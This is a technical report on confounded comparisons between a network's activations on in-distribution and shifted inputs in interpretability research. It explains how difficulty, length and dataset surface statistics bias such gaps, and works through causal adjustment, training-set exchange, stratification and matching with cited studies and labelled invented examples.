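# Confounded comparisons between in-distribution and shifted inputs in interpretability studies

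## What is compared, and why a difference is ambiguous

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a trained neural network between its input and its output. A common study design compares the network's internal state on two sets of inputs, one that resembles its training data and one that departs from it in some way. Researchers treat the difference in internal state as an effect of the departure. They use such comparisons to find where a network goes wrong on unfamiliar inputs and to build alarms that flag such inputs. But two sets of inputs almost always differ in more than one respect, and the internal state depends on much besides familiarity.

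### Activations and how researchers summarise them

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which does simple arithmetic with stored numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit the training data, after which the weights no longer change. For each input, each layer produces a vector of numbers called its activation, which can be large. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies a network that, halfway through, turns a single view of a maze into 128 grids (called channels) of 16 by 16 numbers, or 32,768 numbers. A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each layer produces one vector per token. Researchers often keep only the vector at the last token of the prompt, because the model computes its next word from that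 position. "Representation" means the information that such vectors carry.

Nobody can interpret thousands of numbers by eye, so studies summarize them. The crudest summary is the mean activation of one unit (one coordinate of the vector) over a set of inputs. Another is the accuracy of a probe, a simple classifier, usually linear, that predicts some property from the activations. Researchers train the probe on inputs whose property they know and test it on held-out inputs. If it is more accurate than always guessing the most common answer, the activations contain information about the property. This does not show that the network uses the information, as Kazei (2026) points out in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*.

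Sparsity describes how much a few large numbers dominate the vector. *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation* (Jin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) measures it mainly with Top-k Energy, which is the sum of the largest k percent of the squared numbers in the vector divided by the sum of all the squared numbers. A value near 1 means that a handful of coordinates account for almost all of the total. Because Top-k Energy is a ratio, doubling the whole vector doesn't change it.

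Similarity measures compare two networks by tabulating how similar each network's activations are for every pair of inputs, then comparing the two tables. *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (Cui, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) describes a flaw in this method. Images with similar pixels also tend to get similar activations in the early layers of almost any network, so two networks can score as similar because of the images used to compare them. On a standard similarity index, two networks whose weights the researchers had scrambled with random noise scored 0.99, while a trained network and a version of it trained further on the test images' dataset scored 0.95.

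### In-distribution and shifted inputs

An in-distribution input comes from the same distribution as the model's training data, even if it was not in that data. A shifted input comes from a distribution that differs from the training distribution in some stated way.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent (a program that chooses actions) to steer a mouse through randomly generated mazes to a piece of cheese, which was always in the top-right corner during training. New mazes with the cheese in that corner are in-distribution, and mazes with the cheese elsewhere are shifted. In the shifted mazes, the agent tended to ignore the cheese and head for the corner.

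For language models, one common comparison is between questions about facts from before the training cutoff and questions about later events. Kazei's benchmark contains both. The boundary between in-distribution and shifted inputs is less clear here than in a maze, because a large language model's training text is so vast that it is hard to name anything wholly outside it.

A vision classifier might be trained on ImageNet-1K, a collection of photographs in a thousand categories. *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023) distinguishes two ways that new images can differ from this training data. In a semantic shift, the images show categories absent from training. In what this literature calls a covariate shift, the categories stay the same but the appearance changes, as when sketches replace photographs. The rest of this report uses "covariate" in its wider statistical sense, to mean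 a measurable property of an input, such as length, difficulty or distance to the goal, that may affect activations.

### The standard study

The researcher picks a set of in-distribution inputs and a set of shifted ones, runs the network on both, and records the activations at one or more layers. The next step is to compute the same measurement on each set. The difference between the two results, before any correction, is the raw gap. If m(x) is the measurement on a single input x, then

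raw gap = (average of m over the shifted set) − (average of m over the in-distribution set).

In one variant, a researcher trains a probe to tell the two sets apart and uses its accuracy above chance as the gap. Researchers usually attribute the gap to the shift.

*Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) follows this pattern with 200 in-distribution and 200 shifted images. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites an activation as a longer list of features, most of which are zero and many of which people can name. For each image, a vision-language model judged whether the strongest features in each layer fitted the picture. They fitted less well on shifted images, and the gap was larger in later layers. The paper advises reading that layer pattern "diagnostically rather than causally", since a mismatch in a late layer may come from an earlier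 one. This caution about where in the network the difference arises is sensible, but it leaves open which property of the images produced the difference.

Other papers are less cautious about attributing a difference to a particular cause. *Sparsity as a Key* (2026) compares the average activation profile for images of a class with the profile for images from other datasets that the network wrongly put in that class. The peak typical of in-distribution images was weaker and more spread out for the images from other datasets, which the paper calls a "structural disruption". *Detecting Neural Network Failures through Spectral Analysis of Internal Activations* (2026) describes distinct signatures that shifted inputs leave across the layers. Its shifted inputs (rotated, displaced or noisy images) also cause more errors, so the signatures could come from the shift or from the errors.

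### Three sources of one gap

Suppose some measurement differs between Kazei's questions from before and after the training cutoff. The network may process the later questions differently because the facts they ask about were missing from its training data. But the later questions are also harder. Qwen3-1.7B, the main model in the study, got 47.3 percent of the earlier questions right and 19.5 percent of the later ones, so the measured difference might also appear between easy and hard questions of any date. The wording differs too. Nearly every later question names a year, so a probe that detected the digits of a recent year would separate the sets very well. Kazei makes the same point about probes for correctness. If a benchmark consists of easy early questions and late ones, "correct" and "before the cutoff" become nearly the same label, and a probe trained to predict correctness may in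 effect have learned to predict the date.

These sources can all contribute at once, and the size of the raw gap contains no hint of the proportions.

Question difficulty can confound a probe's results even in a study without a shifted set. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, trained a probe on activations from the first 48 tokens of a model's reasoning to predict whether the eventual answer would be right. On synthetic logic puzzles, the probe scored a random correct answer above a random incorrect one about 76 percent of the time. A probe can do this by recognising hard questions, without detecting anything about how the model reasons through them. On 1,164 further questions, the model's confidence in its own tokens, combined with simple facts about the question, predicted correctness about as well as the probe did. When Kirin compared two answers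 to the same question, which removes the difference in difficulty, the probe still scored the correct answer higher 74 percent of the time. The probe was therefore detecting more than difficulty, but Kirin could not determine how much difficulty contributed. A study comparing in-distribution and shifted inputs would face the same uncertainty if its shifted set contained more hard questions.

Researchers also blur difficulty and shift when they describe their results. Jin and colleagues put "shift" in their title, but in the text they define what they study as difficulty, and they report sparser activations for harder inputs. *A New Framework to Analyse the Distributional Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports the opposite pattern in one case, where an image classifier's activations for king penguins were much denser on a shifted dataset than on the original one. These results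 don't contradict each other, because the networks and measures differ, but it would be rash to treat either sparse or dense activations as the mark of a shift.

Surface statistics are the source of difference that is easiest to underrate. In *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, Liu and He (2024) trained a network to identify which of three large web image collections a picture came from. It was right 84.7 percent of the time, compared with 33.3 percent for guessing, and a network with only 7,000 parameters still reached 72.4 percent. When they instead drew the "datasets" at random from one collection, the task quickly became intractable, so the classifier was finding real differences between the collections. They interpreted part of what it learned as semantic, because its features were also somewhat useful for recognising objects.

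In *What Are We Really Measuring?*, Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026) dispute how large that part is. The collections differ in the original resolution of their images, and resizing every image to a common size leaves traces of that resolution. Networks identified the dataset well even on procedurally generated images with no meaningful content. When the researchers clustered the real images by content, using features from a model whose training discourages sensitivity to resolution, the clusters matched the datasets at close to chance level. Clustering is less sensitive than a trained classifier and could miss modest differences in content, so they may underestimate those differences. Either way, the problem for comparing activations remains, because networks can easily tell apart two collections that look alike to people, even after resizing.

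The same problem occurs with text. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) points out that researchers testing for evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use, have trained probes on sets that also differ in prompt format. A starker case comes from membership inference, the task of determining whether a text was in a model's training data, which is a very direct test of familiarity. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) examined eight published test sets for this task and found that classifiers that never used the model outperformed the best existing methods, because the texts from inside and outside the training data came from different distributions.

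### Why the two sets differ so often

A difference is ambiguous partly because somebody else usually collected the second set, at another time and by another procedure. Yang and colleagues describe an example with ImageNet. Researchers wanted images of new categories and worried that existing test sets contained old ones by mistake, so they assembled cleaner sets by hand from other sources. The images from those sources also differed in appearance. Yang and colleagues criticise several datasets, including iNaturalist, Textures, NINCO and OpenImage-O, for a narrow domain or for possible hidden shifts of this kind. *Sparsity as a Key* shows that the disruption it reports is consistent across these same four datasets. That consistency makes it less likely that a quirk of one dataset explains the result, but it does much less to rule out a weakness that all four may share.

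In other cases the researcher creates the shifted set by deliberately changing one thing, and other things change with it. For example, moving the cheese out of its corner also changes the path length, the straight-line distance and often the direction the mouse must take. These affect what the agent does. Mini and colleagues used three such distances to predict whether the network would go to the cheese, and were right in 82.4 percent of mazes, compared with 71.4 percent for always predicting that it would. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy*, which compares activations in the same network, reports in a footnote that the mouse is closer to the goal on average in its in-distribution mazes.

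Adding steps to a problem has similar side effects. In Kirin's logic puzzles, deeper proofs require more rule applications and also tend to need longer working. About a quarter of the sampled answers never reached a conclusion that could be marked right or wrong, usually because the model hit its token limit on the deeper proofs, and Kirin excluded them. Comparing shallow with deep proofs in such data would therefore also mean comparing answers that differ in length and in how they were filtered.

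Careful construction of the shifted inputs can remove some of this ambiguity. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) uses a toy model trained only on TinyStories, a collection of machine-written stories that should contain no typos. The shifted inputs have one typo in each of a chosen percentage of words. The typos don't change the length of the text, and because the model processes single characters, they don't change how the text is split into tokens either. Length and tokenisation therefore can't explain a difference between the original and shifted inputs. But typos presumably also make the text harder to predict, and it is hard to imagine one that wouldn't.

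### What a wrong attribution costs

A researcher might find that a unit has a higher mean activation on shifted prompts and call it a "shift detector", even though the shifted prompts in the study are also longer. If the unit responds to length, a monitor built on it will flag long in-distribution prompts and miss short shifted ones. The same mistake can lead a researcher to misidentify the cause of a model's failures. They may find a component that behaves differently when the model fails, but editing it only changes how the model handles long inputs.

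Something similar has happened with image detectors. Yang and colleagues built a test set of new categories from the same parent collection as ImageNet-1K, to keep changes in appearance small, and ran nine detection methods on 13 network architectures. On this test set, recent methods that researchers had credited with progress at spotting new categories barely improved on a simple baseline, and they were more sensitive to changed appearance. Zooming in on a photograph of an ostrich did not change the classifier's answer, but it moved the image down two detectors' rankings by nearly 40 percent. The methods also responded strongly to changed appearance in random, untrained networks. Those responses could not have measured unfamiliarity, because an untrained network has no training data.

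*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) lists this kind of error, in which the quantity measured is not the one the claim is about, among the field's main errors. Its demonstration uses BERT, a language model, with random weights. A probe on the activations for 300 sentences from film reviews still predicted better than chance whether the sentiment was positive, because the words themselves carried that information.

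### What counts as a confound

Neuroscientists met the problem earlier in decoding, which means training a classifier to tell from brain recordings what a person is seeing or doing. Grootswagers, Wardle and Carlson (2016) warn in *Decoding dynamic brain patterns from evoked responses* that a classifier will exploit any difference between the conditions, whether or not it was intended. In their experiment, people pressed one button for pictures of animate things and another for inanimate ones. The experimenters swapped the buttons every block because otherwise the classifier could have told the two categories apart from the brain activity that goes with moving a particular finger.

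The most applicable definition of a confound comes from Snoek, Miletić and Scholte's *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data*. A confound is a variable that is not of primary interest, correlates with what the classifier is meant to decode, and is also encoded in the recordings. Their example is decoding a person's sex from a brain scan. Men's brains are larger on average, and some regions also differ in relative size. A researcher interested in the regions cannot tell from a classifier's success whether it relied on them or on overall brain size. In a two-set study, the label "in-distribution or shifted" corresponds to sex, activations correspond to the scan, and prompt length or distance to the goal can be the confound, as brain size is in the example.

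The words "not of primary interest" make the definition depend on the researcher's purpose. Snoek and colleagues write that "one researcher's signal is another researcher's confound". Someone who wants only accurate prediction may have no confound at all, since any variable that reliably accompanies the target helps. An engineer could accept an alarm for strange prompts that actually responds to length, as long as strange prompts continue to be long. For someone who wants to know why the activations differ, whether length is a confound depends on how they define the shift. In a study of how unfamiliar subject matter affects a model, prompt length is a confound if it differs between the sets and affects activations without being part of the shift or a result of it. If the study is instead about prompts longer than any in training, length is the shift, and correcting for it would remove the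 effect under study.

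## Which covariates should be held fixed

Whether to hold any covariate fixed, including prompt length, depends on why it differs between the two sets and how it affects activations. Causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what would have happened under a different condition, has rules for this decision.

### The raw gap and the adjusted gap

Let S be 0 for in-distribution inputs and 1 for shifted inputs. Let C be an input's covariates and M the internal measurement, such as the sparsity of one layer's activation. The raw gap is E[M | S=1] − E[M | S=0], the average of M over the shifted set minus its average over the in-distribution set.

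The adjusted gap compares only inputs with the same covariates, and then averages the differences over the covariate values c:

adjusted gap = Σ w(c) × (E[M | S=1, C=c] − E[M | S=0, C=c]).

The weights w(c) add up to 1 and describe how common each covariate value is in a population the researcher chooses, such as the shifted set, the in-distribution set or the two combined. The choice matters whenever the shift affects some inputs more than others. For example, if a shift changes activations only on long prompts, weights from a set with more long prompts will give a larger adjusted gap.

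With weights from the shifted set, the raw gap splits exactly into two parts:

raw gap = adjusted gap + Σ E[M | S=0, C=c] × (P(C=c | S=1) − P(C=c | S=0)).

Here P(C=c | S=1) is the share of shifted inputs with covariate value c. The sum on the right uses measurements only on in-distribution inputs. It is the gap that would appear if the network processed shifted inputs exactly as it processes in-distribution inputs with the same covariates. This sum can be positive or negative, so the raw gap can be larger or smaller than the adjusted gap, or have the opposite sign.

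### When the adjusted gap is an effect of the shift

Interpreting the adjusted gap as an effect of the shift requires assumptions beyond the arithmetic used to compute it. *Causal Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks* (Even, Berenfeld and colleagues, 2026) sets out these assumptions for the closely related problem of measuring how much a model's score for a text changes because the text was in its training data.

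For each input, let M(1) be its measurement under the shifted condition and M(0) its measurement under the in-distribution condition. A researcher observes only one of the two. The effect of the shift is the average of M(1) − M(0) over the chosen population, and the adjusted gap equals this effect if three assumptions hold. First, among inputs with the same covariates, the set an input belongs to must be unrelated to its M(0) and M(1) (unconfoundedness). Second, 0 < P(S=1 | C=c) < 1 must hold for every covariate value with a positive weight (overlap). Third, an input's measurement must not depend on the conditions of other inputs.

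Data cannot confirm that a comparison is unconfounded, because the two sets may differ in a covariate that nobody measured. For example, *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) uses a quantity called activation dispersion to separate names that Polish language models know from names they don't. It separated famous athletes from obscure real ones almost perfectly, with an AUC of at least 0.97. (AUC is the probability that a random member of one set scores above a random member of the other, so 0.5 is chance.) But it also separated obscure athletes from invented names, with an AUC of 0.70 to 0.82, although the models should know neither. Token count separated these last two sets no better than chance with the small models' tokenizer, and with an AUC of only 0.64 with the large models'. Holding it fixed would therefore have left most of the difference in place. Something else about the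 invented names, perhaps how plausible they are in Polish, affects the activations.

Adding covariates to reduce confounding makes overlap harder to achieve, because the more a researcher records about each input, the easier it is to tell which set the input came from. D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *Overlap in Observational Studies with High-Dimensional Covariates*, studied a strict form of overlap, in which the probability of belonging to either set stays above a fixed minimum. They proved that strict overlap limits how far the covariate means can differ between the sets on average, and that the limit tightens as the number of covariates grows. With hundreds of covariates, the two sets would have to be nearly balanced already. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) calls this a strong requirement for observational studies.

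### Four roles

Adjusting for every measurable covariate is not a safe default, so researchers have to choose which ones to hold fixed. *Text and Causal Inference* (Keith, Jensen and O'Connor, 2020) gives the standard rule, the backdoor criterion. The chosen covariates must block every path that connects S and M through a common cause, and none of them may be a consequence of S. To apply the rule, a researcher has to work out what role each covariate plays.

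**By-products of data collection.** *Does This Look Familiar to You?* (2025) compares a model's activations on familiar and unfamiliar documents. The familiar ones concern well-known events, people and companies from before the model's release, while the unfamiliar ones include later events, new films and scientific papers. The two sets therefore differ in genre as well as familiarity, and genre surely affects activations. Unfamiliar documents need not differ in genre, since the researchers could have used old scientific papers as well as new ones. Researchers should treat a covariate of this kind as a confounder and hold it fixed. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* points out that two sets that are hard to tell apart on average can still differ in their outliers, so balancing the averages may not be enough.

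A covariate that defines the shift cannot be held fixed. Suppose a model was trained only on texts of up to 4,096 tokens, and a study asks what happens inside it on longer ones. Every input above the limit is shifted and every other input is in-distribution, so if C is length, P(S=1 | C=c) is always 0 or 1. No shifted input can be matched with an in-distribution input of the same length, however much data the researcher collects. The researcher can still hold subject matter fixed, for instance by padding the same question with more text.

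A **mediator** is a property of the model's behaviour that the shift changes and that in turn affects activations. The usual example is the model's error rate. If a shift causes errors, a layer that registers uncertainty will differ partly because the model is failing. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, explains that a mediator is not a confounder because it is one of the ways the cause produces its effect. In its example of graduate admissions at Berkeley, gender may influence which department a person applies to, and the department influences the decision. Holding the error rate fixed removes the part of the shift's effect that runs through errors. This leaves at best the direct effect, and estimating that properly requires further adjustments, as Keith and colleagues note.

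Researchers often select inputs by outcome, discarding those on which the model failed. Selecting on a result of two causes creates a correlation between them. Keith and colleagues recount a standard example, in which a college gives scholarships only for unusual musical talent or high grades. Among scholarship holders, someone without musical talent almost certainly has high grades, even if talent and grades are unrelated in the population.

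In an activation study, a difference between in-distribution and shifted inputs can come from the shift or from the difficulty of the inputs. Take a hypothetical maze agent and two sets of mazes, in-distribution and shifted, each with half its paths 10 steps long and half 30 steps long. The agent succeeds in 90 percent of in-distribution mazes of either length, but in the shifted set it succeeds in 80 percent of the short mazes and 20 percent of the long ones. If the researcher keeps only the successful episodes, the average path is 20 steps in the in-distribution set and 14 in the shifted set. The average activation of a unit that tracks path length and does not respond to the shift will then differ between the sets by the equivalent of six steps, although it did not differ between the full sets.

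Keeping only examples that the model got right is common and often harmless. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) trains one component of its method on 10,000 pairs drawn only from such examples. The paper aims to predict whether the model will be right, and it evaluates its predictions on equal numbers of correct and incorrect examples. The same filter would be risky in a study that compared activations between in-distribution and shifted inputs.

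Whether a covariate is determined before or after the treatment is a rough guide to whether it should be held fixed. *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) finds relatively few good controls among variables determined after the treatment. The textbook recommends adjusting for pre-treatment variables that cause the treatment, the outcome or both, rather than for every variable available.

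### Two kinds of difficulty

Researchers are most likely to want to hold difficulty fixed, but the word covers two quantities. Task difficulty is defined without reference to the model being studied, for example by the number of solution steps or the human error rate, while model difficulty is defined by that model's own results. Task difficulty can be a confounder, because whoever assembled the shifted set may have picked harder problems. Model difficulty is often a mediator, because unfamiliarity itself makes a model fail.

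In Kazei's benchmark, the model is less accurate on questions from after the training cutoff, probably both because those questions are harder and because the facts needed to answer them were missing from training. Matching on accuracy would remove the effect of difficulty, but also the effect of missing facts, which is what the study is about.

A small invented example shows how far apart the results can be. A model fails on 20 percent of two-step problems and 40 percent of four-step problems in-distribution, and the shift adds 20 percentage points to each. One study matches on steps. Another matches on error rate, and the only match it can make is between four-step in-distribution problems and two-step shifted ones, since the model fails on 40 percent of both. Now consider two units in the network:

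| What the unit's activation equals | Gap when matching on steps | Gap when matching on error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Number of steps | 0 | −2 steps |
| The model's error rate | +20 points | 0 |

Matching on the number of steps gives the full effect of the shift in both rows. Matching on error rate produces a spurious effect in the first row, where the shifted problems have fewer steps than the problems they are matched with, and hides a real effect in the second. A study that used either method could truthfully report that it "controlled for difficulty".

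Researchers may still have reason to hold model difficulty fixed, for example if they want the direct effect of the shift. Someone building an alarm for unfamiliar inputs already has ways to detect likely errors, and wants to know whether the activations contain any further information. Holding the error rate fixed is right for that purpose, provided that task difficulty is also held fixed.

The other argument is that measures of task difficulty may miss what makes an input hard for a network. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) compares four human raters with 18 models on short prompts. The models tended to do worse on the subcategories where people did better (rank correlation −0.64 across 19 subcategories). This probably exaggerates the usual divergence, because the writers designed all the prompts to make models fail. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), a meta-analysis of automatic scoring of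 short answers, found no reliable association between how well human raters agreed on an item and how well language models agreed with them. It concludes that the two notions of difficulty are "not interchangeable". Matching on human error rates therefore doesn't remove the confounding if the shifted inputs are harder for networks in some way that people don't notice.

Both quantities can also be partly predicted from activations. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, used about 4,000 problems from a mathematics competition, with difficulty scores based on students' results, and trained probes on activations from just before the model began its answer. The probes' predictions had rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.87 with the difficulty scores and 0.40 to 0.64 with the model's own success rate. Question length predicted the difficulty scores poorly (0.15),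 but a simple model based on word frequencies reached 0.72 to 0.74. Much of what the probes detected may therefore be visible in the wording.

A problem with using model difficulty as a covariate is that it changes with the model's settings. When Lugoloobi and colleagues let GPT-OSS-20B reason at greater length, the correlation between the students' scores and the model difficulty predicted by the probe fell from about 0.65 to about 0.45, even though the problems and weights were the same. The probe's score for predicting the success rate also fell, from 0.58 to 0.40. Some of that decline may be noise, since they estimated each success rate for this model from only five attempts. Even so, a study that matches on model difficulty needs to state how much reasoning it allowed.

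Training also changes how difficult problems are for a model. Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, followed a small mathematics model through reinforcement learning. During training, the probe for human-labelled difficulty became more accurate, while the probe for difficulty derived from language models became less accurate. This favours human labels as the more stable covariate, though they may not capture the relevant kind of difficulty. The same choice arises in the sparsity studies. Jin and colleagues attribute sparse activations to patterns the model has learned only weakly. Weak learning would also cause errors, so matching on errors would remove some of the effect they describe.

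Researchers can use a model's own results without turning them into a mediator by measuring them before the inputs can become familiar to the model. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, did this with OLMo 2 1B, a language model whose training data and intermediate versions are public. They measured how well the version from just before the final stage of pretraining predicted each candidate document. They then paired documents of similar length and predictability, and randomly chose which one of each pair to add to the training data. Because the measurement came first, exposure could not have affected it. Most researchers who study a finished model have no such earlier version and would need a stand-in, such as another model to which both sets are equally new.

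### Embeddings that encode the set

Subject, style and phrasing are hard to turn into a short list of covariates. Researchers can instead match inputs on an embedding, a vector from a separate network that summarises the whole input, but *The Confounder Trap* (Neubrander, Tierney and Volfovsky, 2026) explains how this can fail. The paper studies how a property of a text, such as the sentiment of a product review, affects its readers. An embedding of the full review captures the product category, which should be held fixed, but also words such as "loved" and "hated", which define the sentiment. Positive and negative reviews then occupy separate regions of the embedding space, so no positive review has a comparable negative one.

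The same thing happens if an embedding reveals whether an input is shifted. Let e be the probability that an input is shifted given its embedding, which statisticians call the propensity score, and let R be the lowest error rate that any classifier could achieve when predicting S from the embedding. Neubrander and colleagues prove that, for any margin α between 0 and ½,

P(α ≤ e ≤ 1 − α) ≤ R / α.

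On an input with propensity score e, the best classifier errs with probability e or 1 − e, whichever is smaller. This is at least α when e lies between α and 1 − α, so inputs in that range contribute at least α times their share to the overall error rate R. Their share is therefore at most R/α. For example, if a classifier can tell which set an input came from with 1 percent error, at most 10 percent of inputs have a propensity score between 0.1 and 0.9. A researcher can run this check before matching.

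In their simulations with artificial documents, the true effect was 0.5 and the raw difference was off by 0.110 on average. Reweighting on a representation of the full text barely reduced the bias, to 0.090, and 99.98 percent of documents had propensity scores outside the range from 0.1 to 0.9. Deleting the treatment-defining words before building the representation cut that share to 1.7 percent and the bias to 0.009. LEACE, which erases every linear trace of the treatment from a finished representation, also restored overlap, but the bias returned to 0.110. A confounder necessarily predicts the treatment, so the erasure had removed the confounders as well.

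Deleting words works when a list of words defines the shift. In Kazei's benchmark, a researcher could delete the years before computing the embedding. A shift to new subject matter has no such list, and removing the subject would remove most of what the embedding is meant to capture. Taking the embedding from the network under study would be worse, because it comes close to matching on the measurement itself.

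Adjusting for learned features can work. Even and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model on half of the titles of press statements from the Biden White House. The model's loss separated these from titles issued under Trump with an AUC above 0.95, which suggests heavy memorisation. After reweighting by estimated propensity scores, the AUC fell to about 0.6, close to the value for the training titles against the other half of the Biden titles. For a larger pretrained model, the correction removed nearly all of the signal on collections such as arXiv and GitHub, where the two sets were easy to tell apart. Even and colleagues interpret this as little true memorisation, in agreement with earlier work. However, the bound above leaves the fewest comparable texts in these collections, so those estimates deserve less confidence.

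### Exchanging the training sets

All these difficulties arise because the familiar and the unfamiliar inputs are different inputs. A researcher who can train networks has another option, which is to keep the inputs the same and change what is familiar. Train network A on inputs of type X and network B on inputs of type Y, and then run both on new examples of both types. Suppose that the average measurement is the sum of a part that depends on the inputs (x or y), a part that depends on the network, and an amount δ that appears only when the type is new to the network. The two raw gaps are then

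network A: M(Y) − M(X) = (y − x) + δ

network B: M(X) − M(Y) = (x − y) + δ

and their average is δ. The differences between the inputs cancel, whether or not anyone has measured them. If novelty has a different effect on each type, the average is the mean of the two effects. The design even helps when length defines the shift. With one network trained only on short texts and another only on long ones, a long text is new to the first and familiar to the second, so a researcher can distinguish being long from being longer than anything in training.

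*Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018), an early study of image models, shows how much this can matter. The study trained networks to assign probabilities to images and measured the results in bits per dimension, where fewer bits mean a more probable image. A network trained on photographs of animals and vehicles needed 3.464 bits for new photographs of that kind but only 2.389 for pictures of house numbers, which it had never seen. The raw gap of −1.075 makes the unfamiliar images look more familiar. But a network trained on house numbers needed 2.057 bits for the same pictures. If the two networks are otherwise comparable, novelty therefore added roughly 0.33 bits, and the raw gap had the wrong sign. Nalisnick and colleagues attribute this to the house numbers having about the same average pixel values as the photographs but varying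 less. They also found that the anomaly was "not symmetric", because the network trained on house numbers did not assign higher probability to the photographs. This follows from the formulas, since the difference between the images has the opposite sign from δ in the first network and the same sign in the second.

In *Behavioral signatures of face perception emerge in deep neural networks*, Dobs, Yuan and colleagues (2023) trained networks on inverted faces to study why upside-down faces are hard to recognise. These networks recognised inverted faces better than upright ones, which is strong evidence that the usual disadvantage comes from training and not from inverted images being intrinsically harder.

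Both studies measured the networks' outputs. No study appears to have carried out the full exchange on activations to interpret them, so for activations the design follows from the definitions but has not yet been tested. Two recent studies come close. In one, *Experience Alone Can Generate Human Face Specialization*, Guy, Rosemblaum and Yovel (2026) trained 1,224 networks on varying numbers of White adult faces and tested them all on the same pairs of White and Asian faces, using distances between activations in the last hidden layer. The advantage for White faces grew from 0.016 AUC in networks with fewer than ten training images to 0.175 in those with tens of thousands. The test faces never changed, so their properties alone cannot explain the growth. But if the Asian pairs were harder to tell apart for some other reason, such as image quality, a more skilled network might improve less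 on them, which would also widen the gap. Testing networks trained on Asian faces on the same pairs would distinguish between these explanations.

Dai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representation to Readout*, used random assignment instead of a second training set. They fine-tuned a language model on a random selection of mathematics problems and measured each problem before and after training. They subtracted the average change for untrained problems from the average change for trained ones. Anything constant about a problem, such as its length, cancels in the before-and-after difference. With ordinary fine-tuning, the amount a probe could recover about the next token changed more for trained problems than for untrained ones, and so did the amount the model's own output layer could recover. With two methods based on reinforcement learning, the effect appeared mainly in the output layer.

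Retraining on some inputs can also change the measurements of others, because all inputs share the same weights. In Banaei and colleagues' experiment, training on a document raised its predictability by an average of 0.022 nats per token relative to its untrained partner. (A nat is a unit of information, about 1.44 bits.) But arXiv papers that they never added to the training data gained 0.042 nats per token over a control run, apparently because the model had trained on other arXiv papers. This violates the condition that an input's measurement depends only on its own status. In an exchanged design, types X and Y would need to differ enough that training on one does not make the other familiar.

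The measurement must also mean the same thing in both networks. Unit 40 in one network has no counterpart in a separately trained one, so a researcher has to compare summaries such as sparsity or probe accuracy. For language models, cost is the larger obstacle, because few groups can afford to pretrain one twice. Agents like the maze-solving mouse of Langosco and colleagues cost much less to train. A second mouse could train with the cheese always in the bottom-right corner, and both could then run the same mazes.

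## Matching, stratification and reweighting worked through

Few researchers can retrain the network they study, so most have to take the two sets of inputs as they are and correct the comparison by matching, stratification or reweighting. Each method gives the two sets the same distribution of the chosen covariates. Statisticians developed these methods mainly for medicine and social science. Their "treated" group corresponds to the shifted set, and their "control" group to the in-distribution set.

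An invented example shows what each method does. A network steers an agent towards a goal, and a researcher computes a measurement between 0 and 1, such as Top-k Energy, from one layer's activation. The in-distribution and shifted sets have 1,000 inputs each, and the only covariate is whether the agent is near the goal or far from it.

| | Near the goal | Far from the goal | Whole set |
|---|---|---|---|
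| In-distribution | 0.90 (800 inputs) | 0.60 (200 inputs) | 0.84 |
| Shifted | 0.85 (200 inputs) | 0.50 (800 inputs) | 0.57 |

The raw gap is 0.57 − 0.84 = −0.27. Every gap in this example is negative, so we will call this a drop of 0.27. Some of the drop must come from distance, because the measurement is lower far from the goal in both sets and the shifted set has four times as many far inputs.

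### Stratification

Stratification applies the adjusted-gap formula to bins of a covariate instead of single values. The drop is 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05 near the goal and 0.60 − 0.50 = 0.10 far from it. Weighting these drops by the shifted set's mix of distances gives 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.10 = 0.09, and weighting them by the in-distribution mix gives 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.06.

Both answers are correct, but for different populations. If distance is the only confounder, 0.09 is the average effect of the shift on the inputs in the shifted set, which is the figure a researcher needs to explain the network's behaviour on those inputs. 0.06 is the expected effect of the same shift on inputs with the in-distribution mix of distances.

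Stratification works only if the inputs within a bin are alike. Suppose that in the far bin, the in-distribution inputs average 20 steps from the goal and the shifted inputs average 28, and that the measurement falls by 0.01 with each step. Distance then accounts for 0.08 of the 0.10 drop in that bin. Narrower bins reduce this error but leave fewer inputs in each. *The central role of the propensity score in observational studies* (Rosenbaum and Rubin, 1983) cites William Cochran's finding that five bins remove at least 90 percent of the bias for many continuous distributions.

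### Matching

Exact matching pairs each shifted input with an in-distribution input that has the same covariates, and discards any input without a partner. If the researcher uses each input only once, the example yields 200 near pairs and 200 far pairs, with an average drop of 0.075. This average describes a population that is half near and half far, unlike either original set. The even split arises because the set with fewer inputs in each bin limits the number of pairs there, not because the researcher chose it.

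To estimate the drop for the whole shifted set, a researcher can reuse in-distribution inputs as matches. All 1,000 shifted inputs then have a match, each far in-distribution input is used four times, and the drop is 0.09.

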